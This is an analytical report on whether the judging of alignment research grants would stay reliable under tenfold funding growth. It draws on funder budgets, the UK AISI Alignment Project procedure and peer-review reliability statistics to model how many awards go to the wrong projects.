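# Can alignment grant evaluation stay reliable when funding grows tenfold?

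## Who decides on alignment grants, and how fast is the money growing?

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. AI companies do much of it themselves. Universities, nonprofits and small independent groups do the rest, relying largely on grants from philanthropic foundations and, to a lesser extent, governments. Perhaps a few dozen people work full time assessing proposals and applicants and deciding which to fund. The largest funder's spending on these grants has grown about sixfold in two years. Much more money may follow, because the founders and staff of the AI company Anthropic, and the nonprofit that controls its rival OpenAI, now hold fortunes they say they will give away. Tenfold growth is therefore worth planning for, but it is unclear whether the judgements behind the grants would stay reliable at that scale.

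An alignment grant mostly buys researchers' time and computing power. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives three examples. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems that adapt to their users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict what sort of model it will produce. An evaluator ranking these projects has to compare software, economic theory and numerical optimisation.

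In this report, a grantmaker is someone a funder employs or appoints to investigate proposals and recommend grants. "Evaluator" is a broader term that also covers outside reviewers, panel members, and applicants who review one another.

Reliability is how much a proposal's score depends on the proposal rather than on who reviewed it. Suppose a funder with ten awards to make has a second set of reviewers score the same proposals. Reliability is high if nine of the ten winners stay the same. If only four do, much of the result depended on which reviewers were assigned.

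Validity is how well scores predict what the research later achieves. Reliable scores can still be poor predictions. For example, every reviewer might give top marks to a project on the inner workings of language models that then runs for three years without producing anything another researcher uses.

Bias is a consistent tendency to favor or penalize some kinds of applicants or ideas for reasons other than the quality of the work. If reviewers give the same plan 8 out of 10 under a famous laboratory's name and 6 under an unknown one's, the two-point difference is bias. Adding reviewers reduces unreliability because their random errors tend to average out, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

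### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and it mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

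These figures cover more than alignment research, and they count commitments, which can fund several years of work. For example, a recent recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned, covers two years. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, including biosecurity and farm animals, which is too little to include more than $1 billion for AI safety. Berger may have been counting payments rather than commitments, or his forecast may predate the August commitments. Funding is clearly growing in either case.

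Other funders are much smaller. By rough public tallies, which are partly guesswork, Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may reach $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, may go from $30 million to $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, looks flat at $30 million or a little more. AI companies also pay for some outside work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners, that chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. The tallies add up to about $550 million for the whole field in 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to one another.

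The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, and had given away about $41 million that year. These figures come from Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times on a new tax filing. Little of the $41 million appears to have gone to alignment. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* describes a first round of grants to more than 200 organisations of many kinds. The foundation's giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item of 4 December, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million of it.

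It is hard to work out how much of this will reach alignment research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The safety of AI models is one of four areas this covers, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for AI resilience and disease research combined, without a timetable.

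Anthropic's money is larger still on paper, and further from anyone's bank account. The company went public on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates three pots:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, holds 5% of the shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the flotation. It has no payout timetable.
- Employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion (both at $95 a share). Most holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends gifts later, may sit there for as long as the donor likes.
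- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, about $112 billion at the offer price of $83. The company's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders face the longest wait, up to a year.

At the offer price, the three pots total nearly $250 billion. All of it is in shares, so the total changes daily with the market. The gifts Anthropic has announced outside these pots mostly go to causes other than alignment: $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic also helps fund UK AISI's alignment grants, but UK AISI has not published Anthropic's share.

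Berger expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW explained that this is close to a model that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May, before the flotation. The model assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff will pay out 10% a year of the roughly $370 billion in assets they hold. Most foundations and donor-advised funds are under no pressure to move that fast, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

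The $40 billion is for all causes, from malaria to animal welfare, but it helps in judging whether tenfold growth is realistic. Ten times the field's 2025 total would be about $5.5 billion a year, $5 billion more than donors gave in 2025. If the forecast came true, AI safety would need about an eighth of the new giving. That does not seem far-fetched, since these donors made their money in AI and many of them worry about its risks. Tenfold growth would still be possible if new giving reached only half the forecast, but AI safety would then need a quarter of it.

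### How many people judge it

Nobody has carefully counted the people who evaluate alignment grants. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs are included. The grantmaker spent twenty minutes on the estimate and warned that confidence in it was low. A later tally of staff at each funder adds up to about 110 people, 70 of them at Coefficient, but it probably includes many who do not investigate grants themselves.

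Taking the 30 to 60 at face value, and keeping it fixed while the money grows, gives the following.

| Money per year | Per person, if 60 people | Per person, if 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| $550 million (2025, rough total) | $9 million | $18 million |
| $1.8 billion (2026, rough forecast) | $30 million | $60 million |
| $5.5 billion (ten times 2025) | about $90 million | about $180 million |

Dollars per person are a crude measure of workload. A $20 million proposal does not take twenty times as long to read as a $1 million one, and if funders respond to more money by making larger grants, the number of decisions might hardly rise (though each mistake would cost more). Coefficient's public records showed about 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. On the other hand, grantmakers do much besides judging proposals. The same former grantmaker spent about a third of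 the job on advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring and similar work. Part of the rest goes to active grantmaking, which means finding founders and shaping new projects rather than judging proposals that arrive.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, though people in the field dispute whether grantmakers are the real bottleneck. New funders are recruiting from a small pool. A good candidate for the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* role has at least three years of experience in AI safety, ideally including hands-on research, and could just as well be writing grant proposals as evaluating them.

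More donors may not mean more evaluators. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Coefficient, Longview and the Astralis Foundation among the advisers likely to handle money from Anthropic staff, who are busy and mostly new to philanthropy. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) If that happens, a good part of the new money will go through the same few dozen people. Pollard reported that Berger told a public discussion that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

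### An investigator and a signature

Coefficient and several other philanthropic funders decide by having one person look hard at each proposal. It goes roughly like this.

A proposal arrives, or a grantmaker finds one. At Coefficient Giving, most grants start from the funder's own research. The grantmaker reads the plan and assesses the team. The proposal often changes during this review. The grantmaker may suggest a different budget, ask for a shorter grant, propose a hire the applicant had not considered, or tie the second half of the money to milestones. If the result still looks worth funding, the grantmaker writes a recommendation, which someone more senior approves or rejects. Coefficient shortened this approval step in 2026, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator.

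The method's strength is that an investigator who has spent months in a research area can ask follow-up questions, call people who have worked with the applicant, and notice when a strong project is poorly described. Someone who scores forty forms over a weekend can't do these things.

When an investigator recommends a grant and someone else signs off, the grant usually rests on fewer than two independent judgements. The person who signs off sees the proposal largely through the investigator's write-up, and by then the investigator's job includes arguing for it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a different investigator would have made the same recommendation. An investigator who has helped to reshape a plan is also judging partly their own work. These problems do not show that the decisions are bad, but they do mean that a funder working this way cannot measure its reliability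 from its records. To do that, it would need at least two people to judge the same proposal without consulting each other, which is not part of the ordinary procedure.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI instead used an open call for the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI describes the procedure in detail in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

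Applicants began with a declaration that they were eligible and a short expression of interest. They had up to 500 words for the problem and how they would solve it, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget, along with links to the team's five most relevant pieces of earlier work. After basic checks, UK AISI assessed the forms on five criteria:

1. relevance to its research priorities
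2. feasibility
3. innovation
4. whether the results could be put to use
5. whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to turn the form into a full proposal with the help of a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. Under the rules, a panel independent of the sponsors would judge the proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. Keeping sponsors off the panel addresses one weakness of the investigator's route, because someone who has spent a month improving a plan is badly placed to judge it impartially. According to the award announcement, the full proposals were in practice assessed in depth by expert reviewers, together with a moderation board.

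The timetable was short, with eight to ten weeks between the application deadline and the decisions. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, first-stage results were due on 17 September, full proposals on 15 October, and decisions between 5 and 19 November. The public announcement came about three months later. UK AISI named the winners in the same statement that welcomed OpenAI as a partner, and Business Today (2026) dates OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to 19 February 2026. Applicants may have heard earlier, so the delay in the decisions themselves could be shorter.

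UK AISI said at the time that applications for the next round would open "this summer", but as far as the project's website shows, they did not. By August 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason. Applicants outside the networks of the big philanthropic funders therefore had one fewer place to apply in a year when the money grew quickly.

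The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, so about one applicant in eight got past the short form, and more than half of those were funded. Of the roughly 740 rejected applicants, about 700 were turned down on the basis of a form with 1,200 words of argument. If the institute kept to its own dates, its readers had a week to read what could have been close to a million words. Only the shortlisted applications reached the careful and expensive parts of the procedure, the four weeks with a sponsor and the independent panel.

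That may be a sensible way to use scarce expert time, since many applications to an open call are plainly out of scope and readers can see that quickly. But it means most of the selection happens at the stage with the least information, where the important decisions are about the forms near the cutoff, around hundredth place.

The outcome also depended on how much money was available. New partners brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33, though this estimate is rough because part of the support came as computing credits. The added funding may therefore have lowered the funding line, the score or rank at which a funder stops making awards, by more than twenty places with no change in the proposals. UK AISI's announcement gives the counts but no scores, so an outsider cannot tell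 whether the 33rd proposal was much better than the 60th, or whether a second set of readers would have sent the same 101 through.

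## How often do reviewers disagree about the same proposal?

Judging by other fields, reviewers disagree about the same proposal quite often. Funders in those fields have opened up records of more than 200,000 reviews. In most of these records, differences between the proposals account for between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in individual scores. The rest depends on the reviewer and how they reacted to that particular proposal.

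### Measuring agreement

Suppose three reviewers each score three proposals from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Mean | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The average deviation is how far, on average, a proposal's scores lie from their mean. Proposal A's scores are 0, 1 and 1 points away from its mean of 6, for an average of 0.67, and B and C give the same result. The measure is easy to read, but it ignores how far apart the proposals are. Two thirds of a point is a small error if proposals range from 1 to 7 and a large one if they all fall between 4 and 5.

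The intraclass correlation accounts for the spread of proposals by comparing two variances. A variance is roughly the average squared distance from the mean.

1. **Reviewer variance.** The squared distances from each proposal's mean add up to 2 per proposal, or 6 in all. Dividing by 6 (nine scores, less the three means already worked out from them) gives 1.
2. **Proposal variance.** The three means, 6, 5 and 4, have a variance of 1. Some of that is luck, because the mean of three scores still carries a third of the reviewer variance. Subtracting 1/3 leaves 2/3.
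3. **Reliability of one reviewer.** This is the proposal variance as a share of the total: 2/3 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.40.
4. **Reliability of the mean.** Averaging three reviewers cuts the reviewer variance to 1/3, so the share rises: 2/3 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3) = 0.67.

The same nine scores therefore give 0.40 or 0.67, so a reader who doesn't know which figure a study reports can easily misinterpret it.

If each of A's scores were one point lower and each of C's one point higher, the reviewers would disagree exactly as much as before, and the average deviation would still be 0.67. But all three proposals would have a mean of 5, and the intraclass correlation would drop to zero. (The formula gives a negative number, which statisticians report as zero.) Low reliability can therefore mean that reviewers are erratic, that the proposals are similar, or both.

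### What the records show

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. Its main analysis used the 89,284 reviews that had complete data and at least one comparable review of the same application. On average, a score differed from the application's mean by 0.57 points.

The mean score of an application's reviews, typically three to five of them, had a reliability between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder. For a single review, the range was 0.18 to 0.29. Reaching 0.75, which the researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability, would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

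Two of the funders show why it helps to have both measures. Reviewers at the Kavli Trust were on average a full point away from the mean, compared with 0.54 points at the Foundation Dam. But a single Kavli review was more reliable (0.26 against 0.18), because Kavli's scores were spread about twice as widely.

Hardly any of the disagreement came from reviewers who were habitually harsh or generous. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variance in how far scores strayed from the mean. That is a share of the variation in disagreement, so it does not say directly how much leniency matters. A second calculation does: adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual leniency would reduce average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Some applications divided reviewers more than others, which accounted for 24.1% of the variance. Another 55.2% was left over, mostly particular reviewers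 reacting in their own way to particular applications. (Most of the remainder came from differences between funders, and nearly all of that from Kavli, which had only twelve reviewers.)

Other funders' records give similar numbers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) compiles earlier results and adds two American datasets. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examines 725 biomedical applications with two reviewers each. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) covers almost 25,000 applications to the European Union's fellowship and training grant programme.

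| Funder | Applications | One reviewer | Mean of several | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5 to 4.7 reviews) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Australian Research Council, top 78% only | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues |
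| US biomedical programme | 725 | 0.23 | 0.37 (2) | Gallo and colleagues |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Marie Curie | 24,897 | about 0.40 (inferred) | 0.67 (3) | Pina and colleagues |
| NIH, already funded applications only | 25 | 0 | 0 (3) | Erosheva and colleagues |

The one-reviewer column is the closer match for alignment funders that rely on a single investigator, but it is still a loose one. These reviewers mostly scored written applications, many of them in medicine, whereas an investigator also makes extra enquiries, which may well make their judgement more reliable.

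### Would another panel have funded the same proposals?

A direct way to measure disagreement is to have a second group of reviewers judge the same applications. Cole and colleagues did this in *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981), which later authors often cite as evidence that funding depends partly on which reviewers happen to be assigned. According to Gallo and colleagues, Cole's team attributed some of the disagreement to how reviewers turn opinions into scores, and some to real differences over what good science is.

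Graves and colleagues (2011) had no second group of reviewers, so they simulated one. They used 2,705 proposals submitted to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, described in Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*. Panels of 7 to 13 members had scored the proposals. The researchers redrew each panel's scores at random many times and checked which proposals would still be funded. Wang (2026) reports in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that 59% of the 620 funded proposals missed out in at least some of the redraws, and only 9% of all the applications were funded every time.

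The 59% makes the disagreement look worse than it is, since it counts a proposal that loses once in a thousand redraws the same as one that loses half the time. But the redrawn scores all came from members of the original panel, so the simulation could not show how a different panel would have scored the proposals. Small panels are less reliable. Mayo and colleagues (2006) found that even the top-ranked proposal in a competition would have missed the funding cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers it got. Machine learning conferences have also found large variability in paper scores.

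### Zero agreement, and what it means

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recruited 43 reviewers to score 25 real applications under NIH procedures, with each reviewer scoring about two. They estimated reliability at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14) and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Other writers have since cited the paper as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary.

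Erosheva and colleagues object that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Removing weak proposals lowers reliability even if reviewers are as careful as ever. This is called range restriction, and it is also the problem in the altered example above. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three reviewers together. Erosheva's team then recalculated using only the applications with the best mean scores. When they kept fewer than about 70% of the sample, the reliability estimate was zero.

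The objection about range restriction is right in principle, but the demonstration exaggerates the effect. Selecting applications by the same scores that are then analysed removes differences due to luck as well as real ones. In Pier's study, new reviewers scored applications that had already won funding on the basis of earlier reviews. If quality and reviewer error are both normally distributed, and reliability across the full range is 0.34, a rough calculation gives a reliability of about 0.2 when new reviewers score the top 18%. That is low, but still above the upper end of Pier's interval. Some applicants had revised their applications before winning, which would have made the 25 more alike, and 25 is a small sample. Range restriction probably explains much of Pier's result, but perhaps not all of it.

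In any case, funders do have to choose within a restricted range, because screening removes the weak proposals and the hard decisions are among those that remain, such as the 101 that UK AISI shortlisted for 60 awards. Erosheva's team replies that the NIH tells reviewers to score each application against the whole range of possible ones, so reviewers may concentrate on separating bad from good and make less effort to separate good from very good. Reviewers asked only to compare strong proposals might do this better. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, a shorter paper by the same three authors, argues that existing scores cannot show whether they would, because nobody gave the reviewers that task.

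### Why the Marie Curie reviewers agreed

Pina and colleagues describe reviewer agreement in the Marie Curie programme as high. Three reviewers independently scored each proposal from 0 to 100, and half of all proposals had an average deviation of 5.4 points or less.

Much of this is because the scores were close together. Final scores averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 11, so reviewers were using only the upper part of the scale. An extra 5.4 points would have moved a mid-ranked proposal above nearly a fifth of all proposals.

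The reported intraclass correlation of 0.67 also overstates how closely individual reviewers agree, because it almost certainly describes the mean of three reviewers. When two reviewers scored a proposal on the same criterion, such as scientific quality or impact, their scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. Adding the criteria together would raise that to about 0.4 for the total score, and a reliability of 0.40 for one reviewer gives 0.67 for the mean of three.

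Still, 0.40 is the highest figure in the table. Pina and colleagues suggest that the applications were of high quality, but that would tend to lower reliability by making them more alike. The format may have helped, since more than four fifths of the proposals were for individual fellowships, which follow a common template. Reviewers agreed more closely on these (a median deviation of 5.2 points) than on training networks (6.3) or partnerships between universities and industry (7.3). Agreement on the researcher was among the lowest of any criterion, so the data don't support the idea that a fellow's track record is easier to judge than a research plan.

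Reviewers also disagreed more in the panel for economics, the social sciences and the humanities. There, 22% of proposals had either one clear dissenter or three reviewers whose scores all differed by at least 10 points, compared with 14% overall. This is a concern for funding calls that evaluate economic theory and machine learning proposals together.

### Attempts to raise agreement

Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it doesn't necessarily make their result reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in mock NIH panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, while agreement between panels was −0.05. The NIH had again already funded these applications, which lowers the figures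 but doesn't explain why agreement would rise within panels and fall between them. More likely, the reviewers on each panel persuaded each other of a view that other panels didn't share.

A Finnish team, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), had two randomly formed panels score the same 65 proposals. According to Wang, the panels' scores after their meetings agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In the Marie Curie programme, the score after the consensus meeting was within 10 points of the earlier average for all but 1.5% of proposals. But Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up, though these changes were not necessarily improvements.

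Only one proper trial has tested whether feedback helps reviewers agree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam to get either a personal report comparing their scores with the committee's or only a chart of the committee's scores as a whole. The average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal narrowed in both groups, from about 2.1 to about 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. Personal reports had no detectable advantage over the chart, though a trial this small could have missed a modest one. Perhaps both kinds of feedback helped, or perhaps the reviewers improved with another year's experience. The trial had no group without feedback, so it can't separate these explanations.

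The same paper describes an experiment on **training** by Sattler and colleagues (2015), in which an 11-minute video raised the intraclass correlation from 0.61 to 0.89. The participants matched ready-made descriptions to the right points on a scale instead of reviewing proposals, so the experiment mainly tested whether they had learned the scale. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the wider literature that training reviewers brings little or no improvement.

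Matching proposals to specialists seems, if anything, to increase disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected the hand-picked experts in the Norwegian data to agree more than general panel members, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. The experts may have received the most difficult applications, so this doesn't prove that expertise causes disagreement. Gallo and colleagues asked reviewers to rate their own expertise and found that specialists gave harsher scores, and that pairs of specialists differed slightly more than less specialised pairs. Among the 15% of applications with the best average scores, both reviewers put the application above the cutoff only about a third of the time, whatever their expertise. They agreed on about 82% of the rest, partly because even careless reviewers will usually agree to reject when most applications fall below the cutoff.

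More time per review may reduce disagreement slightly. In the Norwegian data, in-depth reviews showed about 6% less disagreement than ordinary panel reviews. These findings don't justify using reviewers who don't understand the subject. Specialists can spot errors that generalists miss, and two generalists may agree because they both overlooked the same flaw.

### When disagreement is worth something

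Hesselberg and colleagues classify disagreement the way Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein do in their book *Noise*. The scores for proposals A, B and C at the start of this section can illustrate this classification.

Reviewer 3 scores every proposal exactly one point higher than Reviewer 1. This is level noise, a tendency to score generously or strictly. It does no harm if both reviewers score every proposal, since their rankings are the same, but it is unfair when different proposals go to different reviewers. A funder can correct it with simple arithmetic if each reviewer has scored enough proposals to show the tendency.

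Reviewer 2 is the only one who prefers B to A. If this reflects a lasting preference for B's kind of project, it is pattern noise. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, found such preferences when they interviewed reviewers for French hospital research grants. Of 34 reviewers, 12 considered originality the most important criterion, 10 chose methodology and 4 chose feasibility, although all used the same official criteria. If A is original but hard to carry out, and B is routine but sure to finish, reviewers like these could rank the two differently without misreading either proposal.

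Or Reviewer 2 may have read B on a good day and would have given it a 4 a week later. That would be occasion noise, which is hard to measure because the same person has to score the same proposal twice without remembering the first score. The Norwegian data cannot separate occasion noise from pattern noise.

Researchers disagree about which kind of noise is larger. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a member of Pier's team as saying that reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. That sounds like level noise, but the Norwegian study found very little of it. The Norwegian result is more convincing because it rests on about 22 reviews per reviewer. Pier's experiment had only two per reviewer, which makes it hard to tell a harsh reviewer from one who happened to get two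 proposals they disliked.

Pattern noise is the kind that may carry information. An economist and a machine learning engineer who read the same proposal on incentives for AI systems might disagree because each noticed a problem the other could not see. A funder that only averages their scores loses that information.

If disagreement is informative, proposals with the same average score should turn out differently depending on how much their reviewers disagreed. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett et al., 2018) found no link between the spread of scores and later citations among 227 funded biomedical applications. But these were selected from 2,063 applications, and a proposal with one enthusiastic reviewer and several sceptical ones would usually have been rejected.

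Wang got round this by using papers that a machine learning conference had rejected, most of which later appeared elsewhere. He tested whether a lone enthusiast knows something the other reviewers don't, as some funders assume when they give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to push one proposal through. When the number of extra places was 10% of the number of papers the conference had accepted, choosing papers with one unusually keen supporter did about as well as a lottery. Choosing those with the best average score did better, by almost 8 percentile points of later citations. These results are for papers rather than proposals, and citations are a crude measure of worth. However, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied the same conference and found that papers with inconsistent reviews were cited more.

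Disagreement may be more useful to someone who can investigate the reasons for it. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves after seeing the reviews. They tend to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, and Goldstein and Kearney (2024), cited by Wang, found no significant drop in the projects' short-term performance as a result.

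## What happens to errors when the money grows and the reviewers do not?

The effect on errors depends on how the funder spends the new money. If it makes ten times as many awards from the same applicants, a smaller share of the awards goes to the wrong projects, although the last projects funded are much weaker. If ten times as many people apply and the number of reviewers stays the same, more than four in five awards go to the wrong projects. If the funder makes the same number of grants, each ten times larger, the share of errors stays the same, but each error costs ten times as much.

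### From reliability to wrong awards

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much reliability a funder gains by averaging several reviews. If one reviewer's reliability is R, the mean of k reviewers has a reliability of

kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56, five reach 0.68 and ten reach 0.81. Nobody has published R for alignment proposals. In other fields it mostly lies between 0.15 and 0.4, so 0.3 is a plausible guess, though perhaps slightly optimistic.

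Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, turn reliability into a share of wrong decisions. Their model works like this:

1. Every proposal has a true quality, which is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of reviewers. True quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).
2. Each reviewer's score is the true quality plus a random error, also normally distributed and independent of everyone else's.
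3. The funder averages the scores and funds the top share of proposals, say 10%.
4. The truly best proposals are the 10% with the highest true quality. Any award outside that group is a wrong award.

The errors are uncorrelated with true quality, so the covariance between true quality and the average score equals the variance of true quality. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviations of true quality and the average score gives their correlation, which equals the square root of the reliability of the average score. For three reviewers, that reliability is 0.56, so the correlation is √0.56, or about 0.75.

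The rest is geometry. The share of awards that go to the truly best proposals is the probability that a proposal clears both cutoffs, one on true quality and one on the average score, divided by the share funded. When the funder supports half of all applicants, this works out at 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, and r = 0.75 gives 0.77. Other funding rates need a computer. The wrong-award share is whatever remains, and it depends only on the averaged reliability and the share funded. (Bartoš and Martinková call it the false positive rate.)

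With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.3, the share of awards that go to the truly best proposals is:

| Reviewers per proposal | 5% funded | 10% funded | 50% funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 68% |
| 3 | 44% | 51% | 77% |
| 5 | 53% | 59% | 81% |
| 10 | 64% | 69% | 86% |

If the single-reviewer reliability were 0.2 instead, the 51% in the middle column would drop to 43%.

How selective the funder is matters at least as much as how many reviewers it uses. Bartoš and Martinková found the same when they applied the model to real programmes. They estimated that about 40% of awards were wrong at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded 18% of applications. The estimate was 75% at a biomedical programme that funded 5% of applications and used two reviewers for each, and 18% at an American programme that funded about half of its applicants. When the programmes were compared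 at equal funding rates, the largest gap between their estimated error rates fell from 58 percentage points to 30.

The figures for machine learning conferences are similar. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) fitted nearly the same model to two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. Their fit implies a reliability of 0.29 for one review. With three reviews per paper, when the conference takes a quarter of submissions, it accepts 63% of the papers that belong in the top quarter. When it takes a tenth, it accepts 51% of those that belong in the top tenth.

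Wrong awards often go to proposals that only just miss the true top tenth. With three reviewers and 10% of proposals funded, 51 of every 100 awards go to the true top tenth, 23 go to the tenth just below it, and only about 3 go to the bottom half. The funder is therefore unlikely to waste money on a hopeless project, but it passes over about half of the best proposals in favour of others that are mostly good.

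### Three ways to spend ten times as much

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, gets three reviews of each, and makes 50 awards of $1 million each. Its budget then grows to $500 million, but its reviewers can still write only 3,000 reviews.

| | Proposals | Reviews each | Awards | Share to the truly best | Money in wrong awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 44% | $28 million |
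| More awards | 1,000 | 3 | 500 | 77% | $115 million |
| More applicants | 10,000 | 0.3 | 500 | about 17% | about $415 million |
| Larger grants | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 44% | $280 million |

Real growth will mix the three.

### More awards for the same applicants

When the funder makes 500 awards instead of 50, the share of wrong awards falls from 56% to 23%, even though the reviewers are no better. The task is easier because "truly best" now means the top half instead of the top 5%, so random selection would be right half the time. Reviewers' picks are right almost nine times as often as random picks when 5% of applications are funded (44% against 5%), but only about one and a half times as often when 50% are funded (77% against 50%).

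Meanwhile, the funded projects get weaker. When 5% of proposals are funded, a proposal at the funding line has an expected true quality 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, better than roughly 89% of proposals. When 50% are funded, its expected quality is exactly average. The average funded project drops from about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to 0.6. A funder that tracked only its error rate would think its selection had improved, even though it was funding weaker projects.

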